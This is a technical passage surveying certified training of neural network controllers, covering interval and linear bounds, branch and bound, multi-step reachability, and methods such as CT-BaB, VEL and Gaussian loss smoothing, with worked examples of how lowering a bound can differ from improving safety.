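This takes more computation than interval bounds. Every layer needs ranges for its units, and the tightest version computes each range with a separate backward calculation. Zhang and colleagues give a running time proportional to m²n³ for a network of m layers with n units each. They could bound a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Controllers are usually much smaller, and graphics processors can bound many boxes at once.

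### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller boxes after a verifier's first quick pass, reduces the slack of either method. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the verifier sets a box aside once the box's bound proves the property there, and splits only the remaining boxes in two. The bound for the whole region is always the largest of the bounds on its boxes.

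Smaller boxes tighten the bounds because more ReLU units are decided, and so need no approximation, and because the lines fit more closely around the remaining nonlinear functions. For instance, the lower bound on the product xy is −1 at the centre of the box, where the true value is 0. Halving the sides of the box raises the bound there to −1/4, which cuts the error to a quarter.

Splitting the input range at zero fixes whether each ReLU unit in the example is active. On the right half, where x runs from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so linear bounds need no approximation. They combine x − ax into (1 − a)x and give |1 − a|, the exact worst case. Interval bounds are looser because they still don't track how u depends on x. They put u in [−a, 0] and x′ in [−a, 1], which gives a bound of 1 for every a up to 1. The left half gives the same results by symmetry.

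| Bound on the worst case of \|x′\| | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 2/3 | a = 1 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | a = 1 |
| Intervals, no split | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2 | a = 0 |
| Intervals, one split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no preference |
| Linear, no split | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | a = 2/3 |
| Linear, one split | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | a = 1 |

All four bounds are sound, since none is ever below the true value. But choosing the controller with the lowest bound would give a different controller under each of three bounds, and the fourth would give no reason to choose any of them.

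With enough cuts, minimizing even the interval bound gives the right controller. If the pieces have width w, the bound is 1 − a + aw, so its slack shrinks in proportion to w. Four pieces of width 1/2 give a bound of 1 − a/2, which is lowest at a = 1.

Halving every box along every dimension doubles the number of boxes on a line, but multiplies it by 64 for a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state and by 256 in eight dimensions. To limit computation, the verifier therefore has to choose its cuts carefully. One rule cuts the longest side of a box. Another uses the verifier's existing linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product of coefficient and length, since the bound varies most along that side. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule but note that it does not always help.

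A verifier can use millions of boxes because it runs only once, but training has to use fewer because it must bound them repeatedly. Shi and colleagues still split the region during training, because they found that a single bound over the whole region would be extremely loose.

### What gradient descent does with the bound

Interval propagation consists of additions, multiplications, absolute values and maximums. CROWN also uses the slopes and intercepts of its lines. These are simple formulas in p and q, which depend on the weights of earlier layers. Software that differentiates an ordinary training loss can therefore also differentiate the bound. The formula has kinks, for instance where an undecided unit becomes decided, but so does ReLU, and training handles both by using the slope on one side. Cuts between boxes stay fixed during a weight update, so the gradient passes through the bound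 on each box as usual.

In counterexample-guided training, the gradient shows how to reduce the violation at one state, whereas the gradient of a certified bound shows how to lower a ceiling over every state in a box. But since b = v + s, the gradient of the bound is also a sum:

db/da = dv/da + ds/da.

In the example, v is the worst case of |x′| minus the permitted 1, so v = −a. Plain intervals have a slack of 2a. If a increases slightly, v falls at a rate of 1 and the slack rises at a rate of 2, so the bound, which is their sum, rises at a rate of 1. The optimiser receives only the bound, so descent reduces a, although increasing it would make the controller better.

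Suppose training starts at a = 0.5, where the controller halves the distance to zero, and lowers a by 0.1 per step. After five steps, a is 0 and the controller does nothing. The bound on |x′| has improved from 1.5 to 1, but the true worst case has risen from 0.5 to 1.

The property is true at both the start and end of this run, but plain intervals can prove it only at a = 0. Judged only by the loss and the final proof, the run looks like a success because the bound fell steadily and the verifier now accepts the controller. A term that penalises violations found by search, such as the one in Shi and colleagues' loss, would have done little to prevent the change. No position violated the property during the run, so the term would have been zero, except perhaps near the end if it included a small safety margin.

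Linear bounds would have proved the property at the start. A common loss, which Shi and colleagues also use, becomes zero once the bound is below its limit by a small margin, and then it no longer changes the controller. With this loss and linear bounds, a controller at a = 0.5 or a = 1 would stay there. The location of the lowest bound therefore matters mainly while the bounds do not yet prove the property.

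With a stricter requirement, training can lower a sound bound and still make a safe controller unsafe. Suppose the property is |x′| ≤ 0.25, which holds for every a from 0.75 to 1. Linear bounds without a split never go below 1/3, so they cannot prove it for any controller. If training starts at the ideal controller, a = 1, the bound is 0.5 and the loss is positive. Descent then lowers a to 2/3, where the bound and the true worst case are both 1/3, so the property no longer holds.

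A search for counterexamples would help here. If its loss term had enough weight, it would push a back up whenever the property failed, and training would settle near a = 0.75, where the property barely holds. One split at zero would solve the problem, because the linear bound would then be exact and the controller at a = 1 would pass immediately.

In this example, minimizing a looser bound gives a better controller than minimizing a tighter one. Linear bounds with a fixed slope of 1/2, as in Fast-Lin, give 1 − a/2 without any split. They are never tighter than the bounds with the best slope, and at a = 2/3 they are twice as large. Yet they are lowest at a = 1, the best controller, while the best-slope bounds are lowest at a = 2/3. The direction of training depends on how the slack changes from one controller to the next. A large slack that hardly changes has little effect on the direction,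 though it may prevent a proof.

This calculation doesn't show how often real training goes wrong in this way. Networks with many weights have other ways to reduce slack, and Gowal and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on interval bounds adapted until those bounds were close to exact. Finding out how much such adaptation reduces performance requires experiments with both loose and tight bounds.

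### How errors grow over repeated steps

If |x′| ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1], the interval is forward invariant, so bounding one step is enough. Properties with a horizon, such as the drone's 20 steps past an obstacle, need a bound on every step. The usual method encloses the states reachable after one step in a box, then repeats the process with that box as the starting region.

Any slack in the bound on one step then enlarges the starting region for the next. In the example, plain intervals multiply the width of the box by 1 + a at each step. With a = 0.5, the bound on the position after 20 steps is 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,325, although the point is less than a millionth of a unit from zero. Linear bounds multiply the width by 0.5, which is exact. If the bound on one step is tight enough to show that the box shrinks, the next step starts from a smaller box, and earlier errors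 fade.

Splitting the starting region once may not be enough. With a = 0.5, the interval calculation for the half from 0 to 1 gives a range of −0.5 to 1 after one step. That range contains zero, so both units are undecided again. Without another split, the next range is −1 to 1.25, and the calculation can no longer prove even that the point stays within the original interval.

In more than one dimension, boxes lose information even when each step uses the smallest possible box. For example, if a plant rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, the smallest upright box around a square after one step is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but the box computed step by step is 16 times as wide. This happens because each box includes corners that no state can reach, and the next box has to cover those corners too.

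*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the current state as a linear function of the starting state plus a small interval for the remaining error, instead of converting to boxes between steps. In the rotation example, the linear part would represent the turn exactly and the error would stay at zero. To carry this form through a neural network, the method requires CROWN's upper and lower linear functions to have the same slope. The result is then also a linear function plus an interval, so the next step can start from it.

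They compared the volume of the computed sets with the volume covered by sampled states. For a neural model of a quadrotor's motion, the median ratio was 1.32 over the basic horizon and 1.89 over one five times as long. For a neural controller in a closed loop with the quadrotor's equations of motion, the median ratio rose from 1.86 to 18.6. Splitting the starting region into eight parts along the quadrotor's three angles reduced the ratio of 18.6 to 6.2.

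Sampling misses some reachable states, so these ratios overstate the slack. But they also exclude the worst failures, the runs in which the computed set became infinite. These made up 42% of closed-loop runs without splitting and 24% with it. An interval-based tool that Shen and Chou tested on the quadrotor's equations returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases.

Long horizons can also make the gradient very large. The interval bound for the one-weight controller after K steps is (1 + a)^K. At a = 0.5, its derivative with respect to a is 1 for a single step but about 44,000 for 20 steps. A gradient that large would overwhelm the rest of the loss. Shen and Chou saw the same kind of instability early in training, when their reachable sets were very large. They penalise the logarithm of one plus the total width of the sets and lengthen the horizon gradually. In the one-weight example, taking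 the logarithm of one plus the bound reduces the derivative from 44,000 to about 13. But the derivative is still positive, so descent would lower a towards zero and switch the controller off.

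## Training the controller on the bound

Li and colleagues teach both counterexample-guided training and the newer certified training in their May 2026 tutorial, so the newer method has not replaced the older one.

### What counterexample-guided training leaves out

Let g(x) be the violation at a state x, positive where the property fails. Counterexample-guided training repeatedly searches the region for states where g is positive, then changes the weights to lower the sum of g over those states. Some researchers have searched with exact solvers, which are slow. Yang and colleagues, whose 2024 controllers are the usual point of comparison, instead follow the gradient of g towards states where g is larger. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region.

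The loss is zero when the search finds nothing, so it is the same for controllers D and E in the first section's table. Both clear the obstacle by the same distance, but only E has a proof.

The attack value is also a proxy, but it errs in the opposite direction from the bound. Since a is at most v, the optimiser can lower a by making bad states harder to find. This would show up in a final verification but not in the loss.

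A proof can also fail because of states that never appear in simulation. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, list three kinds of states that can cause a failure: states that really are unsafe, impossible states added by the verifier's approximations, and states the system passes through between control steps. An ordinary training simulation records only the states the system actually reaches at control steps, so it misses the last two kinds. A controller that performs perfectly in simulation can therefore fail verification without giving the training program anything to correct.

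### A loss over thousands of boxes

Shi and colleagues call their method CT-BaB, for certified training with branch and bound. They first described it in 2024, and the figures here come from the version they published in June 2026. The method divides the region of interest into boxes that cover it without overlapping. For each box i, the program computes a certified bound bᵢ on g and runs ten steps of gradient search to obtain an attack value aᵢ. The loss is

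L = average over boxes of [max(bᵢ + ε, 0) + λ·max(aᵢ + ε, 0)] + region term.

The margin ε is 0.0001. The region term, weighted at 0.1, keeps the region of attraction from collapsing. To save time, the program computes the ranges of the hidden units with intervals and uses linear bounds for the rest.

A box contributes nothing to the first two terms once its bound is below −ε, so these terms act only where a proof is missing or has almost no margin. Shi and colleagues include the attack term to remove most counterexamples early, leaving the certified term to make the result provable. But they set λ to 0.0001, and aᵢ never exceeds bᵢ, so the attack term is at most a ten-thousandth of the certified term.

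An attack term with such a small weight would not have corrected the one-weight controller from the previous section. With the requirement |x′| ≤ 0.25 and linear bounds without a split, descent moved the controller's weight a from 1 down to 2/3, where the property fails. Between 0.75 and 2/3, the bound falls half as fast as the violation rises, so an attack term could reverse the movement only if its weight λ were above 0.5. A large network may behave differently, since the two gradients can differ more in size. But at the published λ, CT-BaB's protection against this kind of error probably comes from splitting the boxes.

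The loss is an average over boxes, but the property has to hold in every box, so the loss can fall while the worst violation grows. Suppose three boxes each have a violation of 0.2 and training changes these to 0.5, 0 and 0. The average falls to 0.17, while the worst violation more than doubles. Averaging also gives each box the same weight whatever its size, so a part of the region that the program has cut into 1,000 boxes counts 1,000 times as much as an equally large part left whole. This directs training towards the places where proofs are hardest.

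### Splitting where the proof fails

Training starts from a grid of between 12,000 and 58,000 boxes, depending on the system. After the first 100 steps, the program ends each pass through the boxes by splitting every box that still has a positive bound into two halves. Easy parts of the region stay in large boxes and difficult parts end up in small ones, whereas a uniform grid would need small boxes everywhere.

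The program chooses which dimension to cut by trying each one and keeping the cut whose two halves have the lowest total loss. For a six-dimensional quadrotor, this takes 12 trial bounds per box. The verifier rules from the previous section, such as cutting the longest side, need no trials but may cut a dimension that hardly affects the bound. Shi and colleagues report that the trials add only slightly to training time, because as training progresses most boxes have proofs, and graphics processors can handle the others in parallel.

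The number of boxes the method needed grew from 58,080 to 68,686 for the pendulum with large torque, and from 46,336 to 29 million for the quadrotor with full state. Later weight updates can also create counterexamples in boxes that already had proofs, and the program then has to split those boxes again.

Splitting makes the loss harder to interpret, because a cut can lower the bound without changing the controller. A falling loss may therefore reflect a safer controller, a controller that is easier to bound, or finer boxes. To isolate the effect of finer boxes, one can save an early controller and recompute its loss on the final boxes. Splitting is still the better way to reduce slack, because it leaves less slack for the optimiser to reduce instead of the violation.

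The share of boxes with proofs when training ended ranged from 94.0% for the quadrotor with partial measurements to 99.9993% for the pendulum with large torque. The pendulum's figure may be some kind of average, since the missing 0.0007% would be half a box, which a plain count of the final boxes could not give. The percentages are also poor measures of progress, because they rise when a cut splits a failing box into a failing half and a proved half, even though the controller has not changed.

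The α,β-CROWN verifier then completed the proof for every system by splitting further. For the quadrotor with partial measurements, the remaining 6% consisted of about 1.2 million boxes, and the verifier examined 2.7 billion more to settle them, roughly 2,200 per box.

Normally the verifier would start again from the undivided region and find its own cuts. Shi and colleagues changed it so that it can load the boxes from training. The proof is just as strong, provided the loaded boxes cover the whole region and the verifier checks the bound on each one itself.

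### What the quadrotor runs cost

CT-BaB's large savings in verification time are only part of its cost. Shi and colleagues also report training times, which change the comparison considerably.

| System | Counterexample-guided: training + verification | Total | CT-BaB: training + verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min + 33 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, partial measurements | 7.3 min + 94 s | 8.8 min | 11.8 min + 5.3 s | 11.9 min |
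| Path tracking | 12.4 min + 39 s | 13.1 min | 3.3 min + 3.0 s | 3.4 min |
| Quadrotor, full state | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 1.51 h |
| Quadrotor, partial measurements | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 2.8 h |

For the quadrotor with full state, CT-BaB made verification 80 times faster, but the whole run took about a fifth longer because CT-BaB does much of the verifier's work during training. It also certified a much larger region, so the two methods' running times are not directly comparable.

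The times without loaded boxes better show how much easier the controllers themselves had become to verify. Verification was two to three times faster than after counterexample-guided training on the pendulum and path-tracking systems, and about 27 times faster on the quadrotor with full state. With partial measurements, the verifier completed the proof only with the loaded boxes and ran out of time without them, though it had a far larger region to cover.

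CT-BaB also succeeded on the vertical take-off aircraft. An earlier counterexample-guided method had appeared to solve it, but Yang and colleagues found an error in its implementation, and training failed once they corrected the error.

### Proving safety over many steps

The Lyapunov condition concerns a single step, so CT-BaB never has to follow a trajectory. Wu and colleagues, in their 2024 method for verified safe reinforcement learning, train a controller that provably avoids unsafe states for K steps and also earns a high reward. Their loss is

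L = L_RL + λ·L_bound,

where L_RL is an ordinary loss from safe reinforcement learning, which the program computes from simulated runs. L_bound measures how far the verifier's reachable boxes overlap the unsafe states.

In one dimension, suppose the unsafe states lie between p and q and the reachable interval runs from l to u. The overlap cost is

max(u − p, 0) × max(q − l, 0).

The cost is zero if the interval ends before the obstacle or begins beyond it. In an invented example, an obstacle from 2 to 3 and a reachable interval from 1.5 to 2.2 give a cost of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. Moving the whole interval back by 0.1 lowers the cost to 0.16, while pulling both ends inwards by 0.1 lowers it to 0.14. The cost is therefore lower for the narrowed interval than for the shifted one, even though both reach equally far into the obstacle. The cost is also the same whether the interval narrows because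 the controller brings its trajectories closer together or because the slack shrinks.

At the start of training, the bounds are too loose to prove safety over a long horizon, so the program lengthens the horizon gradually. In phase k, it computes where the system can be after k steps from each box of starting states. Boxes whose reachable set touches an unsafe state go into the loss, and the phase continues until none are left or the program reaches its limit on attempts. By the time the program gets to step 50, it has adjusted the controller so that the bounds on earlier steps are fairly tight.

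Training for step 30 can change the weights so that the proof for step 10 no longer holds. To prevent this, the program keeps a buffer of starting boxes whose reachable sets came close to the unsafe states, and the step at which this happened. The loss includes these boxes in every later phase because their reachable sets are the most likely to overlap the unsafe states after a small change in the weights.

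The weight λ changes during training:

λ = min(λ_max, r·L_RL / L_bound).

While λ is below its cap λ_max, the weighted bound term equals r times the reinforcement learning loss. If r is 0.5 and L_RL is 2, the bound term contributes 1 whether L_bound is 10 or 0.1. With a fixed weight, the term would shrink as the bound improved, and the reward would dominate when only the last few violations remained. The program must treat λ as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise L_bound would cancel out, and the gradient would not depend on it.

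Computing gradients through 50 steps of plant and controller takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into blocks. They compute a reachable box at the end of one block, start the next block from that box and send the gradient back through the last block only. In an appendix, they timed 20 rounds of training on a single region with a 20-step horizon. Using blocks cut the time from 152 to 20 seconds for the planar quadrotor and from 187 to 26 seconds for a car avoiding moving obstacles. It also makes the bound somewhat looser, since each new box includes corners that the system cannot reach.

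A block covers several steps because adding one step at a time can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a drone may be safe at step k but so close to a wall, and flying towards it so fast, that no adjustment can keep it safe at step k + 1. A loss that covers several steps can penalise the approach while the drone still has room to turn.

Even so, training may leave some starting boxes without a proof. The program groups these by the obstacle involved and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a controller with a K-step proof. When the system starts, it looks up its initial state and uses the corresponding controller throughout. With a single controller, the proofs covered 97.6% of the starting region for the planar quadrotor with fixed obstacles, 96.9% with moving obstacles and 74.7% for three-dimensional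 flight, and the extra controllers raised all three to 100%.

### Verified horizons and rewards

Wu and colleagues compared their controllers with six safe reinforcement learning methods, none of which trains on verified bounds. In the table, a horizon counts as proved only if the proof covers every starting state. The fourth column gives the best result of any comparison method at the new method's horizon.

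| Task | Steps proved | Longest horizon proved by another method | Best share of starting region proved by another method | Reward | Rewards of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 99.8% | 214 | 326–383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 82.6% | 401 | 287–393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 60.4% | 401 | 339–411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 57.1% | 364 | 362–374 |
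| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 41.1% | 122 | 79–145 |

In lane following, the gap in horizons exaggerates the difference between the methods. The comparison method with 99.8% had 80-step proofs from nearly all starting states, but a few difficult ones limited its full horizon to 7 steps. The gap is more substantial for the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles, where five of the six methods had no 50-step proof for any part of the starting region. But their controllers were safe from at least 99.1% of 10 million sampled starts, so most of the missing proofs must be due to slack. The starts that failed are real violations, and they were more common in some other tasks. The comparison methods failed from about 6% to 12% of starts when the car had to avoid moving obstacles, and from about 11% to 36% within 15 steps of three-dimensional flight. Sampling found no failures with the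 new method in any task.

Each quadrotor step lasts only 0.02 seconds, so the planar proofs cover one second of flight and the three-dimensional proof covers 0.3 seconds.

The reward in lane following is probably low because the car drives below its target speed. At each step the reward is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the target state, which combines position, angle and speed. A total reward of 214 over 500 steps implies an average distance of at least 0.85, compared with at least 0.27 for the best comparison method. The safety limits are 0.7 for position and about 0.79 for angle, so a car driving at its target speed would have to spend much of the episode near both limits to average 0.85. Low speed is a simpler explanation, but the published averages are not enough to confirm it.

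### Training against a verifier that has no gradient

CT-BaB and Wu and colleagues' method both need a verifier that supports automatic differentiation, which many reachability tools for physical systems do not. Wang and Zhu's method, VEL (verification-based learning), trains a controller against one of these tools, Flow*.

Their controllers are short programs instead of neural networks. The one for an oscillator has nine adjustable numbers. It tests whether a weighted sum of the two state variables is positive and then applies one of two linear formulas. Flow* encloses all the states the system passes through, including those between control steps, so its proofs rule out the kind of collision that the drone's 20-moment property allows.

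The loss is the largest violation in these enclosures of the safety limits and of the requirement to end in a target region. A loss of zero therefore proves that the controller meets both requirements. To estimate the gradient, the program adds a small random change to the controller's parameters and runs the verifier, then does the same with the opposite change. The difference between the two losses indicates whether that direction raises or lowers the loss. The program averages over N random directions, so every update takes 2N verifier runs. This is feasible because the controllers are small. For a simple neural controller of the same oscillator, two specialised tools took more than 100 seconds per verification, while Flow* verified VEL's final program in 1.7 seconds.

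Wang and Zhu obtained proofs for all 14 of their benchmarks. Seven of the initial controllers passed without any training on the verifier's output. The other seven had performed well in tests, and Wang and Zhu attribute their failed proofs to approximation errors. Training reduced their loss to zero in 2 to 196 seconds, which gave the missing proofs. If Wang and Zhu are right about the cause, VEL mainly reduced approximation error here, and the controllers may have been just as safe before training. They note that the method can also stall at a positive loss, which leaves the controller unproven.

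### Penalising the spread of the actions

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier's enclosures to train a controller to tolerate measurement errors, without putting a safety property in the loss. If each measured value may be wrong by up to ε, the possible inputs form a box around the measured state. The program represents this box as a zonotope, a set described by a centre point and the directions in which it extends, and propagates it through the controller to obtain an enclosure of every action the controller might choose.

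As is common in reinforcement learning, training uses an actor network, which is the controller, and a critic network, which estimates the total future reward of an action. The program treats the centre of the action set as the ordinary action and uses the critic to improve it. An additional term penalises the logarithm of the set's diameter, with a weight divided by ε. Another setting divides this penalty between the spread of the actions and the spread of the critic's estimates.

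A controller that always returns the same action would have an action set of zero size, but it would have no control over the system. The loss depends on the logarithm of the set's diameter, so halving the diameter from 0.02 to 0.01 improves the loss as much as halving it from 2 to 1. The incentive to shrink the set therefore never weakens, and only the reward keeps the controller responsive to its measurements. Chaudhury and colleagues' penalty on the volume of reachable sets carries a similar risk, although it applies to the whole closed loop.

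In the best case, Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for measurement errors nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning. The smaller sets help because the controller reacts less to measurement errors and the verifier's approximations are tighter on small sets. The loss contains no obstacle or speed limit, so it cannot show whether the controller is safe, and the proof has to come entirely from the verification afterwards.

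### Starting policies, split budgets and dimensions

Wu et al. and Wang and Zhu both start from a controller already trained to do the task with reinforcement learning. A controller starting from random weights could satisfy an avoid property by learning to stand still. Starting from a competent controller makes this less likely but does not prevent it, as the lane-following rewards suggest.

The limit on splitting boxes affects how training changes the controller. Shi and colleagues let the collection of boxes grow until memory runs out, which never happened in their experiments. Wu and colleagues set a budget and a smallest permitted box size, from 0.025 for the cars down to 0.00625 for the three-dimensional quadrotor. Once the program reaches such a limit, training can lower the loss only by changing the controller. A tight budget therefore leaves more slack in the bound and pushes training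 harder toward a controller that is easy to bound.

Splitting the state also limits how large a system these methods can handle. Spread evenly over the quadrotor's six dimensions, Shi and colleagues' 29 million boxes would give about 17 slices per dimension. The same fineness in 12 dimensions would take about 840 trillion boxes. Wu and colleagues handled a 12-dimensional quadrotor by keeping the starting region small, with nine of the variables between −0.05 and 0.05, and by cutting mainly the dimensions that appear in the safety limits. They also used a much shorter horizon than for the other tasks.

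The networks are small too. Shi and colleagues' controllers have eight units per hidden layer, and the networks that model the plant in Wu and colleagues' experiments have two layers of 6 to 16 units. Shi and colleagues name low dimension as the main limitation of their work and suggest splitting on whether units inside the network are active or inactive, as well as on the inputs. Shen and Chou (2026) use linear descriptions of the reachable set, which are another way to reduce the need for fine boxes, but some of their closed-loop quadrotor runs still ended with infinite sets.

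## Telling a safer controller from one that is easier to verify

Two controllers can choose the same action in every state and still get very different certified bounds. For example, the controller u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) equals −x, and for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the exact bound |u| ≤ 1. Suppose the network gains two more units that both compute ReLU(x), with output weights 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so the action stays the same. But interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that they are always equal, so the bound on |u| rises to 6. Linear bounds with the best slopes give 3. If training then shrinks both added weights to zero, the interval bound falls back to 1 and the controller behaves exactly as before.

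Large networks can contain many less obvious redundancies of this kind, so a falling bound alone is weak evidence of safety. Chaudhury and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this from control, because they included a loss term to reward tighter bounds.

### What the four loss terms measure

At every training step, Chaudhury and colleagues use CROWN to compute a box around the states the vehicle can reach after each step of its journey. The controller's loss is a weighted sum of terms calculated from these boxes, with no reward from a simulator. The paper defines four basic terms.

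The goal term is the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal, regardless of the box's size. Lowering it normally means steering the vehicle closer to the goal, so the term mainly targets the vehicle's behaviour.

The overlap term measures how much of each reachable box lies inside a second box, which surrounds either the goal or an obstacle. If the reachable box runs from l to u in some dimension and the second box has its centre at g, the shared length is

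max(min(u, g + 0.5) − max(l, g − 0.5), 0).

The term multiplies these lengths across the dimensions and adds the results for all the steps. Overlap with an obstacle falls if the vehicle steers away, but also if the slack shrinks. Training should increase overlap with the goal, but looser bounds can increase it too. Suppose the goal runs from 6.5 to 7.5 in one dimension. A reachable range from 6.8 to 7.2 proves that the vehicle is inside the goal in that dimension and scores 0.4. A range from 6 to 8 scores 1, even though it does not prove this.

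The volume term, which adds up the volumes of the boxes, counteracts this incentive. It is the term that targets the bound, although a controller can also reduce the total volume by bringing its trajectories closer together, which is a real change in behaviour. Volume is also a crude measure of tightness. A box 3 units long and 0.01 wide has a smaller area than a square with sides of 0.2, but it could stretch across an obstacle.

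The invariance term penalises changes in the box's edges between consecutive steps late in the journey. It targets both the vehicle's behaviour and the bound, since the vehicle has to settle and the boxes have to stop growing. Chaudhury and colleagues added it because sampled trajectories often suggested that the vehicle would stay near the goal, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. With the term, the box for step 23 of a unicycle's journey lay inside the box for step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the step-22 box once inside. That box is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, around a goal with sides of 1 unit.

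Anyone who reuses these terms should check the signs of the weights. For the main obstacle experiment, the paper gives a weight of −15 to overlap with obstacles and 20 to overlap with the goal. In a loss that training minimises, those signs would reward collisions and penalise reaching the goal. The goal weight has the opposite sign in two of the other experiments, so the signs printed for the main experiment are probably a mistake.

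### Tighter bounds on the same driving

When Chaudhury and colleagues raised the volume weight from 0.05 to 4, the unicycle's boxes became much tighter while its driving barely changed. They estimate that getting similarly tight bounds for the controller with the smaller weight would require a method that uses far more computation, such as branch and bound.

This shows that training can remove slack while leaving behaviour nearly unchanged. It doesn't show how often this happens, since the paper compares only one pair of controllers and gives no volumes for their boxes. The loss also had no obstacle term, so there was no collision property on which to compare the controllers. Both controllers trained on CROWN's boxes throughout, so the experiment compares two weights on the volume term rather than training with and without a verifier.

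*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) reports a similar effect outside the field of control, in surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slow calculation inside a larger optimisation problem. Penalising the width of the network's interval bounds cut the time needed to solve one such problem from over 700 seconds to under 1 second, without making the network's predictions less accurate. The same effect could explain the faster verification that Li and colleagues report for certified training, so we cannot tell from verification time whether a controller became safer.

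### What fast verification is good for

Reducing slack can be useful even when it doesn't make the controller safer. Training that turned controller D from the first section's table into E would not make the drone less likely to crash, but it would give the engineers a proof as valid as one obtained by making the drone fly better.

Chaudhury and colleagues are mainly interested in verification during operation, when the requirement may change. A new obstacle makes an old proof irrelevant, and the vehicle needs a new one within a fraction of a second. Suppose that a drone brakes whenever it cannot prove that its next 20 steps are safe. If the bounds are loose, it will often brake when there is no danger, and tight bounds would prevent most of those stops. Training that only tightened the bounds would therefore make the system more useful, and probably safer, since operators are less likely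 to switch off a monitor that rarely gives false alarms.

Shen and Chou similarly use fast bounds for planning. Their planner generates many candidate sequences of actions and scores each one on the task and on the size of its computed reachable sets. It then refines the candidates by following gradients and repeats the process as the robot moves, so a slow verifier would not work here, however precise it was. They tested the planner on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including on real hardware.

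This defence depends on the bounds eventually yielding a proof, because reduced slack is only a potential benefit until then. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that their penalties are soft, so a trained controller may still fail its specification.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Reducing slack by training on tighter bounds has often given worse results in image classifiers. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five ways of computing bounds on four standard image collections. They measured the share of test images for which the method could prove that no small change to the pixels would change the label. None of the tighter methods consistently beat plain intervals.

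The table shows their results for the convolutional networks on two of the collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The tightness score measures how well each method certified a network trained in the ordinary way.

| Method | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
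| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. hBox uses intervals for undecided ReLU units and tracks everything else exactly. CROWN-IBP (R) finds the ranges of the hidden units with intervals and then applies CROWN. Shi and colleagues use essentially the same combination for controllers. CROWN-IBP (R) produced the one exception to the pattern, beating intervals 41.1% to 40.4% with a small network on pictures of clothing.

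With a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter method would certify at least as many images as training with a looser one. Jovanović and colleagues prove this by considering the network that does best under the looser method. The tighter method can certify every image that the looser one certifies on that network, so its own best result must be at least as good. The theorem concerns how many images can be certified, not true safety, so it is consistent with the one-weight example, where the tightest unsplit bound favoured a worse controller. When a tighter method does worse in practice, gradient descent must be failing to find the good networks, and the paper attributes this failure to the continuity and sensitivity of the loss.

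CROWN's bound is not always continuous. A slight change in a weight can make it jump, because the method gives the line under an undecided ReLU a slope of either 0 or 1. The paper's example is the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the weight in training and x lies between −1 and 1. For any w up to 1, the true minimum of the output is 1. When w is just below zero, CROWN uses a slope of 0 and its lower bound is also 1, but when w is just above zero, it uses a slope of 1 and the lower bound is only w. At w = 0.01, the gradient points towards a larger w, even though reducing w to just below zero would raise the bound from 0.01 to 1.

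Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the weights of the first layer by an amount δ and work out what formula the bound follows. With intervals, it consists of straight-line pieces. With CROWN or DeepZ, it can be a ratio of two polynomials in δ of degree up to

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1),

where M is the number of units per layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. For two hidden layers of eight units, the limit is 384. This is an upper limit and real losses may be much simpler, but functions of high degree can have many local minima where gradient descent stops.

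One experiment varies the number of jumps separately. The researchers loosened the intervals by widening each one by a fixed amount before every ReLU. They then made versions that were always tighter because they widened the intervals by less, but by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. With the widening set to 1, the fixed version, which has no jumps, certified 80% of digits. A version with few jumps certified 82%, and one with very many certified 57%. Tightness therefore helps, but enough jumps can outweigh it. The researchers also tried to repair the existing methods, but improving one property usually harmed another, and none of the repaired methods beat intervals.

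### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) kept the tight bounds and changed the optimiser. The method averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns sudden jumps into slopes and makes local minima shallower. In one test, weight changes of about a millionth left the loss rough, changes 50 times as large removed a bad local minimum, and changes 500 times as large flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

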